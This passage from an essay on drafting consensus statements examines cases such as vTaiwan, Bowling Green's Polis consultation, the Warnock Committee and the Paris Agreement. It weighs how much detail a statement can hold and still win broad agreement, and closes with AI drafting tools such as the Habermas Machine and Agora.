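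Audrey Tang, who worked on the process and later became Taiwan's digital minister, has summarised the consensus as requiring Uber to pay taxes, display its registration prominently and provide proof of insurance. An inspector could check each of these. On another occasion, Tang described it as agreement that fair registration, fair insurance and fair taxation are very important. A company that paid no tax in Taiwan would violate the first version but could argue that it satisfied the second. Someone judging an old agreement therefore needs the statements that people voted on, because even a participant's summary can make the result seem more or less specific than it was.

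Conditions like these can attract both sides because they address a fear without settling the whole dispute. One statement voters saw, according to Tang, was that private passengers still need commercial insurance against accidents. A taxi driver could approve it because it removes an unfair cost advantage, and an Uber passenger because the insurance pays out after a crash. Safety in general remained divisive. Uber reported from its own analysis of the votes that 81% of people who had used the service agreed with one statement about safety, compared with 34% of those who had not.

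The consultation was smaller than some accounts suggest. Shareable reports 3,000 participants, but no statement in the published data received more than 808 responses from the two opinion groups combined.

The three conditions also left important matters open, including fares and whether Uber drivers would become taxi drivers, and the dispute over these continued for years. In December 2016 the Taipei Times (2016) cited a poll in which 76.4% of residents of Taiwan's six largest municipalities wanted Uber to stay and 87.4% wanted public hearings on how to manage such businesses. In May 2019 Uber said it was "extremely disappointed" with a new transport regulation. Tang says that Uber now operates as a registered taxi fleet that does not undercut metered fares, while ordinary taxis no longer have to be yellow and may charge more when demand is high. That settlement also gave each side something,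 but regulators and companies worked out most of its details after the vote.

### Near-unanimous ideas in Bowling Green

In early 2025, officials in Warren County, Kentucky, asked residents of Bowling Green and the surrounding area what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. The organisers' report, *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes on Polis in 33 days. Participants submitted 3,940 ideas, and more than half won agreement from at least 80% of the people who voted on each one, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*.

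Some of the most popular ideas were fairly concrete. StateScoop lists bringing in more medical specialists so that residents need not travel to Nashville, and using existing retail space before building more. Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* (2025) reported several statements that nobody voted against:

| Statement, shortened | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Improve and beautify Old Louisville Road | 58 | 0 |
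| Build stormwater infrastructure around the Barren River | 52 | 0 |
| Colleges should work with local industries to train graduates for in-demand careers | 52 | 0 |
| Affordable housing for young people | 29 | 0 |

The statements about the road and the river name a place and got at least as many unopposed votes as the general ones. But a place name can make a statement sound more specific than it is. Repaving Old Louisville Road, planting trees along it, or putting out a few flower pots would each arguably improve and beautify it. None of the four statements mentions a cost.

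The vote counts are also small. On average, about 263 people, or one participant in 30, voted on each idea, and these four had far fewer votes. If 29 people chosen at random all approve a statement, support in the whole population could still be as low as about 90%. With thousands of ideas to choose from, some will be unanimous by luck. This is a reason to put the most promising statements to everyone in a final vote, as the peacebuilders did.

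The subject of a proposal seems to have mattered more than its level of detail, since the ideas that divided residents were not consistently more specific than the ones they agreed on. Tech Brew's *How a small Kentucky city used AI to help chart a course* (2025) lists private schools, marijuana legalisation and a proposed branch of Dave & Buster's, a chain of arcade restaurants, as contentious. The Dave & Buster's proposal is very specific, but legalising marijuana is arguably no more specific than building stormwater infrastructure.

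Costs and methods reduced support. Residents broadly agreed that the county needs more affordable housing, but were more divided about providing it through rent regulation, mandates or taxes. Cycle lanes were popular unless a proposal involved a large tax rise or took much space from cars, and specifying protected, continuous lanes seems to have increased support.

It is hard to know how widely the agreement extended beyond the participants. Lukensmeyer (2026) writes in *Democracy in Practice* that they closely mirrored the community. But the organisers stored no demographic data, so the votes cannot be used to confirm this or to calculate a group minimum for renters, farmers or immigrants.

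Much of the detail disappeared after the vote. About 100 volunteers in eight working groups combined the results with their own ideas, and BG 2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) reduced these to nine priorities. They include "Weaving wellness into every area of our lives" and telling the area's story with "oneness". The summary of the infrastructure priority promises a nationally known approach to planning but does not mention stormwater or any particular road. The plan is more concrete about leisure, naming a larger convention centre, a children's centre or museum and an indoor sports complex. It also recommends five-year cycles with measurable milestones. The people who combined the results left out details that residents had not voted down, perhaps because a 25-year plan cannot list thousands of projects.

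### Briefing people before they decide

Most participants in Bowling Green voted on a line of text without knowing what the proposal would cost or what the alternatives were. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives large samples of Americans this information first, in surveys it calls policymaking simulations. Respondents read a short briefing on a problem and a concrete proposal, rate arguments for and against the proposal, and then make a recommendation. Experts with opposing views check the material beforehand for accuracy and balance.

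The proposals can be as detailed as a clause in a bill, even on a subject that politicians of both parties consider politically risky. In a 2022 survey on the finances of Social Security, the American public pension system, about four in five respondents supported applying the payroll tax to earnings above $400,000. About three-quarters supported raising the retirement age gradually from 67 to 68. Large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats supported each proposal, so both were bridging statements that included a specific figure.

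The respondents had learned that the system would run short of money and how much each measure would help, so they were weighing unwelcome changes against a shortfall they also didn't want. Someone who sees only "Raise the retirement age to 68" may compare it with keeping everything as it is. The survey shows that specific measures can win broad agreement among people who know the trade-offs, but it doesn't show how the same statement would do in a Polis conversation or after months of hostile advertising.

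A vote in Fort Collins, Colorado, tested whether an assembly's specific plan could persuade people who had not taken part in it. Lukensmeyer describes a long dispute over 165 acres of public land where a university stadium had stood. Some residents wanted to restore it as natural habitat, others wanted trails and sports facilities, and neighbours worried about traffic. The city council appointed 20 residents by lottery to an assembly, which spent 30 hours hearing from experts and advocates and deliberating.

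The assembly proposed a combination of habitat restoration, recreation, outdoor learning and space for cultural events that no interest group had suggested. It assigned uses to different parts of the site and divided the work into phases. Supporters of a single use then collected enough signatures to put their own plan on the ballot. The council put the assembly's plan on the same ballot, and voters backed it.

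The Fort Collins vote illustrates how a plan with more parts can beat a simpler one when each part gives a different group something it wants. It does not show how much support a plan loses by being specific, because both plans on the ballot were more specific than "Use the land well". The assembly's reputation may also have helped, since voters who trusted the assembly could support its plan without studying the details.

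### Policies more popular in detail than in name

People sometimes approve of a measure but reject the general label it belongs under. One example is the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance reform that Congress passed in 2010. In November 2016, the health research organisation KFF found that only 43% of Americans viewed the law favourably, but 85% liked the rule that lets young adults stay on their parents' insurance until age 26, and 69% liked the ban on refusing cover to people with existing illnesses.

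Part of the difference comes from the law's name, which people associated with President Obama and his party. But the law also required most people to have insurance or pay a penalty, and only 35% approved of that. Someone could like most of the provisions and still oppose the law because of the penalty.

Polling on background checks for gun buyers comes closer to comparing versions of one proposal that differ in specificity. In June 2022, 92% of Americans told Gallup they favoured checks on all gun sales, while 66% wanted stricter gun sale laws in general. Federal law did not require checks for sales between private individuals, so universal checks would have made the law stricter. At least a quarter of respondents therefore supported a specific change that would make the law stricter but did not say they wanted stricter laws in general.

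Suspicious voters among them may have heard "stricter laws" as a step towards banning guns. Others may have believed that every sale already required a check. The general question also let people choose to keep the laws as they were, which could have attracted those with no firm view.

When states put background checks to a binding vote, support was much lower than in the polls. Washington's voters approved them in 2014 with 59%. In 2016, Nevada's voters approved them with just over 50%, and Maine's rejected them, with 48% in favour. Campaigning and turnout probably explain some of the gap, but the ballot measures were also more detailed than the poll question. They covered many loans and gifts as well as sales, and opponents in Maine argued that hunters would need a check before lending a rifle to a friend. The poll's wording, "background checks on all gun sales", was specific enough to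 reassure people who disliked the label, but it didn't settle disputed cases such as loans between friends.

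## Choosing which details to fix and which to leave open

Every statement leaves something open, so a drafter has to choose what. The poll question on background checks, for example, left open the matter of loans between friends. People who say a specific statement can win broad agreement if properly scoped may mean several things. The statement could fix an action but not the reasons for it, or decide particular cases instead of principles. It could apply only in some places or for some years, use figures set by a separate vote, or require more of some parties than of others. Each choice attracts and repels different voters, and a drafter can combine them.

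### Fixing the action and leaving the reasons open

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls an agreement incompletely theorized when the people who accept it do not agree on every step of the reasoning from general theory to particular decision. They may share a principle but dispute what it requires. Americans favour racial equality, for example, but are divided over affirmative action. Legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules must be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety", and officials who took no part in the agreement then had to decide what those words meant. The voters whom Prothro and Grigg interviewed also agreed on the principle of minority rights but disagreed about what it required.

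People may also agree on an outcome but disagree about the reasons for it. Three people can support the same law protecting endangered species, one because humans have duties to nature, another because losing species upsets ecosystems, and the third because an obscure plant may contain a medicine. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that participants in legal disputes who disagree about an abstraction move to something more specific. Drafters of consensus statements often make the wording vaguer instead, until nobody objects.

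One of Sunstein's examples is the United States Sentencing Commission, which wrote guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Its seven members disagreed about how to rank crimes by seriousness. Basing sentences on deterrence was no easier, because no evidence linked small differences in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission instead based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had been giving, without agreeing on the purpose of punishment.

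A better-known example is the US commission on research with human subjects, which worked from 1974 to 1978. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin was on its staff, and Benjamin quotes his account in *The Value of Consensus* (1995). The eleven commissioners usually agreed even on quite detailed recommendations, but the Catholics justified them with Catholic principles and the humanists with humanist ones.

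An agreement of this kind can include people who would never endorse the other side's theory. Sunstein adds that the losing side gives up less. Someone who loses a vote on an outcome has lost one decision and can still argue from the same principles next time. This kind of agreement also suits people with limited time, including nearly everyone who takes part in an online consultation.

Beauchamp (1994), in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, complicates Toulmin's account. Congress had told the commission to look for basic ethical principles, and the commissioners adopted three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. They could therefore agree on abstractions as well as recommendations. In a 2004 interview published by HHS, the US health department, Toulmin said the commissioners had been too easily satisfied with stating the principles and had not thought enough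 about how to balance them in particular situations. The commission had both kinds of incompletely theorized agreement, and a researcher who needed to know what was allowed would have learned more from the detailed recommendations.

People can also agree on a bad action. Sunstein's example is a rule that nobody under 20 may work, which everyone could understand and apply even though it would be unjust and inefficient. Sentencing guidelines based on past sentences may preserve the prejudice in them, which an argument about the purpose of punishment might have exposed.

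People who support a law for different reasons may disagree about how to apply it when circumstances change. Suppose a rare beetle turns out to have no medical use and no effect on its ecosystem. Of the three supporters of the species law, only the one who believes in duties to nature still has a reason to protect the beetle, and the law's text doesn't settle which of them was right. Publishing people's reasons next to the statement, without asking anyone to endorse them all, is probably enough for a single action, such as raising the minimum wage on a given date. But a rule that officials will apply for decades needs either an agreed purpose or someone with authority to interpret it.

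### Voting on cases instead of principles

Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, drew a general method from their experience. In *The Abuse of Casuistry*, they argue that people understand right and wrong mainly through clear examples, such as obvious cruelty or obvious fairness, and can judge a harder case by comparing it with these.

One clear case for the commissioners was the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. Toulmin recalled in the interview that nobody would defend it, so the commissioners could compare harder cases with it. But he wrongly described the study as a series of injections of cancerous substances. A group that relies on cases should write them down, because otherwise its members may compare new cases with different memories of the old ones.

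Participants in a consultation can vote on cases before anyone drafts a rule. A group discussing low pay might vote on whether a restaurant may count tips towards the minimum wage, whether a bakery must pay a 17-year-old apprentice the full rate, and whether an agency must pay a carer for hours spent asleep at a client's house. The drafter then writes a rule that fits the answers with a high group minimum. This rule is specific from the start, because each answer excludes some possible rules.

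Chen and Zhang, who wrote *Judgment Sieve*, and their colleagues proposed writing policies for AI systems this way in a project called Case Law for AI Policy. They would collect questions that people might put to an AI system, ask experts which details matter, use a language model to generate variations, and have the public judge how the system should respond to each. The judged cases would then serve as precedents.

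*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes asking more than 1,000 people around the world how OpenAI's models should behave and comparing their views with the Model Spec, the company's existing document on the subject. The respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements, choosing the changes itself. This agreement is different from a vote for the text, because people can agree with a rule's results in the situations they considered and still reject the rule when they see how far it extends.

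Cases also have drawbacks. Whoever picks them can leave out the awkward ones, and *Getting Down to Cases*, a critique of Jonsen and Toulmin, raises the problem of deciding which cases matter morally. A list of decided cases also does not settle new ones. Deciding that restaurants may not count tips, for example, does not settle whether a taxi firm may. People decide new cases by analogy, and Sunstein warns that officials can agree on a bad analogy because they overlook a relevant difference.

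Beauchamp replies that cases and principles are compatible. A principle needs cases to give it content, and a case needs a general norm to show which of its features matter. The Model Spec has both kinds of material. OpenAI describes it as a mixture of background values and explicit rules, with a process for modifying individual elements. The drafter of a voted statement can likewise publish a short rule with the decided cases beneath it, and state which takes priority if they conflict.

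### Narrowing the scope

In the 1980s, Britain's Warnock Committee had to recommend whether to allow research on human embryos. People who believed an embryo had the same moral status as an adult opposed all such research. Others thought its status was much lower and pointed to the benefits for treating infertility and preventing miscarriage. According to Benjamin, most of the committee recommended allowing research for 14 days after fertilisation and banning it after that. Each side got part of what it wanted, and the limit was exact enough for an inspector to enforce.

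Benjamin calls this a compromise, because members who accepted it kept their own moral views and could later try to change the policy. The committee agreed on what the law should be, but this is not evidence that its members had come to see embryos in the same way. A published statement based on a compromise should claim agreement only on the policy.

Narrowing a statement's scope can make it less specific. "Raise the minimum wage to £15, except in firms with fewer than ten staff" rules out less than the same statement without the exception, because it permits any wage in small firms. Adding "where it should be £13.50" makes it more specific again. Leaving out the small-firm rate may keep the votes of both small-firm owners and their employees, but only if each group imagines a different rate.

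A condition can reconcile two aims that conflict in some circumstances. Beauchamp discusses doctors who do research on their own patients and so have duties to both present and future patients. Banning the combination would remove the conflict but could stop valuable work. He suggests allowing both roles only if the doctor fully discloses them and any conflict of interest to the patient. An outsider can check whether the doctor did so, or whether "official unemployment is below 7%", but not whether "economic conditions allow".

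Pilots are most useful when an objection is based on a prediction. A shop owner who expects a £14 minimum wage to put her out of business might agree to a two-year trial in two towns, because she thinks it will prove her right. Someone who opposes any legal minimum wage has no reason to change their vote. Some supporters may withdraw their support because they suspect the trial is a delaying tactic. Drafters can address this concern by specifying who will measure the results and what result would be enough to extend the policy to the whole country.

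An expiry date reassures people who fear that a mistake will be permanent, but it also gives the policy's opponents an advantage. If a rise lapses in 2031 unless parliament renews it, opponents can end it by preventing a vote. If it continues unless parliament repeals it after a 2031 review, supporters can keep it by preventing a vote. Two drafts with the same review date can therefore appeal to different groups.

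The drafter can also name someone to decide what the group could not. Benjamin describes a hospital ethics committee that spent two years on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse lifesaving blood transfusions. Some members thought these patients had the same right to refuse as other adults, while some doctors regarded the fetus as a second patient. The committee gave up on a policy, set out the competing principles and left the decision to the patient and her clinician. This did not settle what to do when the two disagree, which was the original question.

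A useful delegation names one person or body, limits what they may decide, sets a deadline and specifies what happens if no decision is made by then. Delegating also gives that person or body power over the outcome, which some voters will see as a reason to reject the statement.

### Settling numbers separately

A group that agrees on a policy may still disagree about a figure in it. The group can vote on the policy without the figure, then ask each member for their preferred figure and use the median, or middle, answer.

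If the 30 voters in the low bloc of the earlier wage example name £12, the 40 in the middle bloc name £14 and the 30 in the high bloc name £16, the median is £14. In a vote between £14 and £13, the middle and high blocs choose £14, which wins 70 to 30. In a vote between £14 and £15, the low and middle blocs choose £14, which wins by the same margin. The median voter's favourite beats every other figure, as it beats every other fixed policy in an election.

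The median also gives people little reason to exaggerate. If everyone in the high bloc named £30 instead of £16, the mean would rise from £14 to £18.20, but the median would stay at £14. Someone who wants more than the median can only move it by naming a figure below it, which would lower it.

Both properties depend on each person having one favourite figure and liking other figures less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose that three equal blocs rank £12, £14 and £17 as follows:

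| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £12 | £14 | £17 |
| B | £14 | £17 | £12 |
| C | £17 | £12 | £14 |

Bloc C wants a wage high enough to replace in-work benefits (£17) or, failing that, one that small firms can easily afford (£12). It ranks £14 last because it thinks that figure does neither. The median favourite is £14, but two-thirds of voters prefer £12 to £14, two-thirds prefer £14 to £17, and two-thirds prefer £17 to £12. A majority would therefore vote to replace whichever figure the organiser publishes.

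Even with well-behaved preferences, the median can change abruptly if opinion is split. If 51 people want £12 and 49 want £17, the median is £12. If three of the 51 were absent, it would be £17. The organiser can check for this by recalculating the median many times, leaving out a random tenth of participants each time. If the median keeps jumping, the group has no middle position and the statement should not imply one.

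Another problem is that separate votes on figures that depend on each other can produce a combination most of the group likes less than an alternative. Suppose that one-third of a group wants a wage of £15 in 2027. Another third wants £15 in 2030, but would prefer £13 to £15 if the date were 2027. The rest want £13 in 2027. The median wage is £15 and the median date is 2027, so separate votes produce £15 in 2027, even though two-thirds of the group would prefer £13 in that year. The organiser could avoid this by settling the date first and then asking what wage people want for that date, or by holding a vote on complete packages.

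Some people may also reject the median. In the wage example, 70 people would accept £14, but nobody in the low bloc would. Benjamin argues that a group can adopt a majority decision as its own if all members first agreed to settle the matter by vote, and that otherwise the decision belongs only to those who voted for it. By the same reasoning, an organiser should ask people to accept the median as a method before they know the figure, then report how many would accept the result. People who can guess the figure may refuse to accept the method.

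### Letting commitments differ between parties

Scholars of international relations have long debated whether a treaty can be both broad, with many members, and deep, requiring large changes in what they do. Depth differs from specificity, since a treaty could set exact limits that require nobody to change. But the argument for a trade-off between breadth and depth resembles the one about detailed statements, because each added demand gives some country a reason to stay out.

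*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) sets out a common version of that argument. In its example, eleven countries pollute the same sea and are ranked by the limit they want, from strictest to loosest. If all eleven vote on a single limit, the sixth country's preference wins. If only the five strictest join, the third country's preference wins, so the smaller treaty has a stricter limit.

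He argues that this conclusion comes from assuming that every member must accept the same limit. For example, two countries may be keen to clean up a shared lake, while a third wants to keep polluting but would be glad if the others stopped. Loosening the first two countries' limits does nothing to persuade the third to join. A treaty with strict limits for the first two and a looser one for the third can leave all three better off than no treaty.

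Gilligan works through an example with five countries. Without a treaty, four would each emit one unit of pollution and the fifth would emit two. One of the four proposes the terms. The table shows emissions if only the four make a treaty and if all five join.

| Country | No treaty | Treaty among four | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
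| Reluctant country | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| **Total** | **6** | **3.47** | **2.18** |

Adding the reluctant country leads the other three to cut more, because they value its cuts enough to accept tighter limits in return. The proposer pollutes slightly more, but total pollution falls by over a third.

The reluctant country would do even better by staying out while the others cut. In the model, it joins because no treaty takes effect until every invited country accepts, so refusing only prolongs the negotiations. Gilligan acknowledges this as a limitation, since real treaties usually take effect without unanimous ratification.

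Some policies have to be the same for everyone, so the trade-off between specificity and breadth of agreement can still apply to a group choosing one speed limit or one voting age. Countries that share a currency also share one money supply, though European governments discussed letting a core group adopt the euro before the rest.

The evidence from trade agreements is mixed. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, report that the few studies comparing agreements at their founding found little sign of a trade-off. They then estimated how much the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and later the World Trade Organization, increased trade between members. Both institutions had their largest effect when they had the fewest members, and the effect became statistically insignificant as more joined. They blame consensus decision-making, which let any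 member block new rules and, under GATT, let a country that lost a dispute block the ruling. If they are right, different obligations will not keep an agreement effective when every party can veto its implementation.

*The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* (Chacha and Nussipov, 2021) tests 234 agreements and finds a trade-off between breadth and depth in the first agreement that a group of states makes, but not in follow-up agreements. Chacha and Nussipov suggest that states learn from the first one. A consultation could likewise start with a modest statement and propose a more demanding one once people have seen the results.

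Tailoring also has drawbacks. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same terms wastes incentives, because compliance is more burdensome for some states than for others, but that negotiating separate terms multiplies the work of reaching agreement. In a wage policy, different rates for large and small firms also mean different pay for the same job, and a firm with nine employees has a reason not to hire a tenth.

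The Paris Agreement on climate change shows what an agreement can achieve when countries' commitments differ. The earlier Kyoto Protocol put countries into categories, whereas Paris applies to all countries but allows for different responsibilities and capabilities, according to IDDRI (2025), a French policy institute. It had 195 parties when ENSURED (2025), a research project, reviewed it. Projected warming fell from more than 4°C to less than 3°C in the decade after its adoption, according to WRI, an environmental research organisation, although cheaper renewable energy may explain much of the fall. C2ES (2025), a climate policy centre, says the world is still off track.

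Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target. In Gilligan's model, the treaty sets a limit for each country, and the others can punish a country that exceeds it. "Large firms should pay £15 and small firms £13.50" resembles Gilligan's treaty because it sets the amount for each type of firm. "Every employer should raise pay as far as it can" resembles Paris because each employer judges what it can afford, so an employer that decides it can't afford a raise still complies.

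### Taking one statement through the choices

Suppose a group in a country with a £12.50 minimum wage starts with "Wages should be fair", which rules out almost nothing checkable. The table adds one choice at a time.

| Choice | Wording added | Now ruled out | Who might leave | Who might join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the action, leave the reasons open | "Raise the legal minimum wage" | A freeze; tax credits instead of a rise | People who think that only the market sets fair wages | People who distrust talk of fairness but want to spend less on in-work benefits |
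| Decide cases | "Tips do not count towards it, and apprentices get it after their first year" | Using tips to make up the minimum; a lower rate for second-year apprentices | Some restaurant owners | Waiters who expected tips to cancel out the rise |
| Narrow the scope | "The pay board may delay the rise once, by up to a year, if official unemployment is above 7%" | Delays by ministers; a second delay | Union members who want no delay | People who fear a rise during a recession |
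| Settle the numbers | "to £14 an hour by April 2029" | £13.50; £14 in 2032 | People whose limit is £13, or who refuse anything under £15 | Owners who feared £20 |
| Let commitments differ | "Firms with fewer than ten staff have until April 2031, and get payroll tax relief until they pay it" | Making small firms pay in 2029; withholding the relief | Employees of small firms; opponents of tax relief | Small-firm owners |

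Some rows add details that permit actions rather than rule them out. Once the group has fixed April 2029, the delay clause permits a rise in April 2030 that the statement would otherwise rule out. The extra time for small firms also permits something that a single deadline would exclude, while the promise of tax relief rules out an option for the government. A drafter who counts ruled-out actions should therefore recount them across the whole text after each change.

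The full statement still leaves open the reasons, the pay of first-year apprentices, and the source of the money for tax relief. It also contains an ambiguity that no single row has. If the pay board delays the rise by a year, small firms may think their deadline moves to 2032, while their employees may think it stays at 2031. The drafter can fix that with a few words, but better wording will not remove the employees' objection to waiting two years longer than everyone else.

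### When scoping becomes evasion

A drafter can use any of these choices to avoid the question that divided the group. In the 1980s, a US presidential commission on medical ethics considered access to health care. Benjamin recounts that its staff wanted to call access a right, but most commissioners did not. They agreed to say that society has an obligation to provide it. A right gives a patient a claim to make, but an obligation on society as a whole may not, so the compromise may have left open more than the reasons for providing access. One critic, Ronald Bayer, argued that the change deprived poorly served patients of language to press their demands. Another, Baruch Brody, thought the commission should have set out rival theories of justice and asked the public to choose.

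The commission's chairman, Morris Abram, and the lawyer Susan Wolf defended its search for agreement. A court can act on a majority, but a commission can only persuade, and they thought it would persuade nobody if its members were divided. This is a good argument for seeking agreement on recommendations that someone can carry out, but a weaker one for seeking agreement on a sentence whose main merit is that both sides can sign it.

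An organiser can check for evasion by listing what participants argued about and marking which disputes the statement settles. If a group spent most of its time on small firms, a precise statement about large ones leaves the main dispute unsettled. The £14 figure would also mean little in a country where most low-paid people work for firms that the statement exempts. If the statement proposes a pilot with no test of success, or lets a board delay a rise "when conditions require", the decision is as open as it was before the vote.

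Some gaps will remain because the group could not agree, and the statement can record them. For example, the sentence "We did not agree on what apprentices should earn in their first year" does not rule out any policy, but it makes it harder for an official to claim later that the group approved one.

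## Asking, drafting and testing so that detail survives the vote

A drafter can choose which details to specify only if participants' details have reached the draft. People who blame the method for bland results say that consultations lose most of the detail before anyone votes, so a bland result is poor evidence of what voters would accept. Following one remark through the process helps to check this. Suppose a shop owner would say, if asked, "I could live with £14 from 2029 if small firms got payroll tax relief."

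### Where the shop owner's remark could get lost

If the organiser opens with "What does a fair economy mean to you?", the participant will probably never mention £14, and no later step can recover it. "Should we raise the minimum wage?" is better, but she can answer it with just a no and a reason. "What is the highest minimum wage you could accept, from when, and on what conditions?" asks for everything in her remark.

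Many systems then merge similar answers. In the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues, Konya and colleagues had the language model split the answers into distinct ideas and write a statement for each. This makes the votes easier to interpret, but it could turn the shop owner's remark into one statement about £14 and another about tax relief. She might reject the first, and the votes would not show that she accepts the two together. Keeping participants' phrases, as the organisers tried to do, preserves a figure or a place name, but not a condition that links two ideas.

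A system that drafts many candidates also has to choose which ones to show. A draft with both £14 and the tax relief may lose to "Support low-paid workers and small businesses" either because people prefer the general wording or because the model wrongly predicts that they do. Finding out which reason applies requires a vote on both drafts.

Critiques can remove detail too. If one person writes that £14 is too high and another that it is too low, a drafter can address both objections by deleting the figure. Tessler and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine as putting revised drafts through the same selection as the first ones, so a date that a critic asks for can still be lost.

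### A drafter trained on approval

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier DeepMind system. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the UK and asked them, in small groups, to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. A language model drafted group statements from these opinions. Participants' approval came into the drafting process when they rated each draft on two seven-point scales, one for agreement and one for quality.

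The researchers trained the drafting model further on drafts with an average quality rating of at least 6, ignoring agreement ratings at that stage to keep a range of positions. They then used the agreement ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much each person would agree with a draft, as the Habermas Machine's reward model does. The finished system wrote 16 drafts, predicted every group member's agreement with each one, and showed the group the draft with the highest average.

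Approval therefore affected which draft people saw more than what the drafting model learned to write. Bakker and colleagues also tested a version that produced a single draft, with no selection step, and people agreed slightly more with the selected drafts. The comparison measured agreement and quality but not specificity. Scoring both sets of drafts for specificity would show directly whether choosing by approval removes detail.

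One of their randomly chosen examples suggests that it might. In a group of three, one person wanted some of the lower speed limits, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths, and the third was mostly content. The system's statement called current limits appropriate and asked for stricter enforcement, especially near schools, and more education about speeding. The statement has some content, but it leaves out the 30 mph limit and the reduction in limits that two of the three wanted.

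A stronger criticism would be that the system wrote generic text that would please anybody. Bakker and colleagues tested this by silently leaving one or two of a group's five opinions out of the drafting. All five people then rated the result. Those whose opinions the system had used agreed with the statement 0.47 points more on the seven-point scale than those whose opinions it had left out (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Both sets of people rated the statement's quality about the same, and the 0.10-point difference could be due to chance.

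Generic text would not depend on whose opinions went in, so it should have pleased the excluded people just as much. The result is good evidence that the statements responded to the group, but not that they were specific. A statement can mention schools for the sake of one member and still leave nearly every policy open. A gap of half a point could also come from a mostly general text with one or two tailored phrases.

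### Whether newer drafters favour vague text

Later research found that some reward models prefer vagueness more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions, most of them about research on language processing, and had a language model write two answers to each, one with many broad claims and one with fewer, more specific claims. Three people judged each pair. Four widely used kinds of reward model disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

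The researchers reduced the problem by retraining the reward models. They took pairs in which neither answer was vague, rewrote the worse answer to make it vague, and trained the models to prefer the better one. The models' disagreement with people over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

People who ask a scientific question want a detailed answer, but some voters may sincerely prefer a general statement. A model trained to mark down all vagueness would predict those voters' choices badly. Before correcting a model, an organiser should compare its predictions with actual approval, separately for general and specific drafts. The model needs correcting if it underestimates support only for the specific ones. This bias may be smaller in the Habermas Machine, because its second model was trained on people's ratings of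 group statements, not on general collections of chatbot answers.

The effect of critique rounds on specificity is still largely unknown. Dong and colleagues analysed the Habermas Machine's first drafts and revisions together, so their results do not show whether revision made the statements vaguer. Organisers who run these rounds can find out by counting the actions that the winning draft rules out before and after each round.

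Repeated rounds can also add detail if the organiser designs them to. *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, tested a method called Dynamic Deliberation. Participants vote on AI-written consensus statements between rounds of discussion, and the AI then proposes topics for the next round to refine and extend the emerging agreement. *Beyond Moderation* reports more nuanced conversations and outcomes, which participants preferred, with the strongest effects among people who began with the most extreme views. A more nuanced statement doesn't necessarily rule out more positions, but this design does have participants return to questions they haven't settled.

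### Agora and the reward for support

In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) scored specificity separately from support. Their program, also called Agora, lets people practise writing policies that others will accept. An AI interviewed 90 Americans about the minimum wage and whether companies should prefer domestic to foreign applicants. When a user types in a policy, GPT-4.1 reads each interview and predicts that person's support from 0 to 100. The user can then reword the policy and see how the predictions change.

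Forty-four university students used one of two versions, assigned at random. In the full version, they could click on an interviewee to hear a 60- to 90-second recording of the person's reasons. The other version showed only the distribution of predicted support. Every student earned $10, and those whose policies won the most support earned another $50.

The researchers scored the students' statements for specificity as follows.

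| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No policy content | "We should make the economy better" |
| 1 | A direction only | "Minimum wage should be raised" |
| 2 | At least one concrete parameter | "Raise the minimum wage to $15" |
| 3 | Several concrete details, often linked | $18, paid for by a tax on the top 1%, with stipends for small businesses |

The average was 1.68 with the full version and 1.57 without the recordings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Predicted support rose to between 70% and 75% in both groups. The clear difference was in whether a statement acknowledged more than one point of view, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1, with averages of 0.59 for the full version and 0.31 without the recordings.

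Hearing people's reasons therefore changed what students took into account, with no sign that it reduced support for their statements. The experiment does not show that statements can include more detail without losing support, because the two groups' statements were about equally specific. It was also small, and a model predicted the support. Its predictions matched the interviewees' own votes 82% of the time, but that check covered only one starting proposal on each topic, not the students' rewordings. One student who added a subsidy for small businesses complained that the model acted as though the subsidy "never existed".

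Interviews with the students show that rewarding support alone can encourage vagueness. One student without access to the recordings described adding words to mask what the statement meant. Another, who had the full version, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may have discouraged specificity, and suggest giving users feedback on quality alongside the support score.

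The topic affected specificity much more than the recordings did. On a 100-point version of the specificity scale, students with the full version averaged 68 on the minimum wage and 44 on hiring, while the other students averaged 62 and 42. The task asked *what* the minimum wage should be but *whether* companies should prefer domestic applicants, so answering the first question almost required giving a number. This fits the claim that elicitation affects specificity. However, students also knew more about the minimum wage, and they all did that task first, so the wording may not be the cause.

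Organisers can use the scale to sort hundreds of drafts, but it counts details, not the actions they rule out. In one example that scores 3, states would match the minimum wage to local living costs and give tax breaks to small businesses that cannot afford the increase. The statement has several parts, yet a state could set almost any minimum wage and still comply. The list of possible actions is better for comparing the last few drafts.

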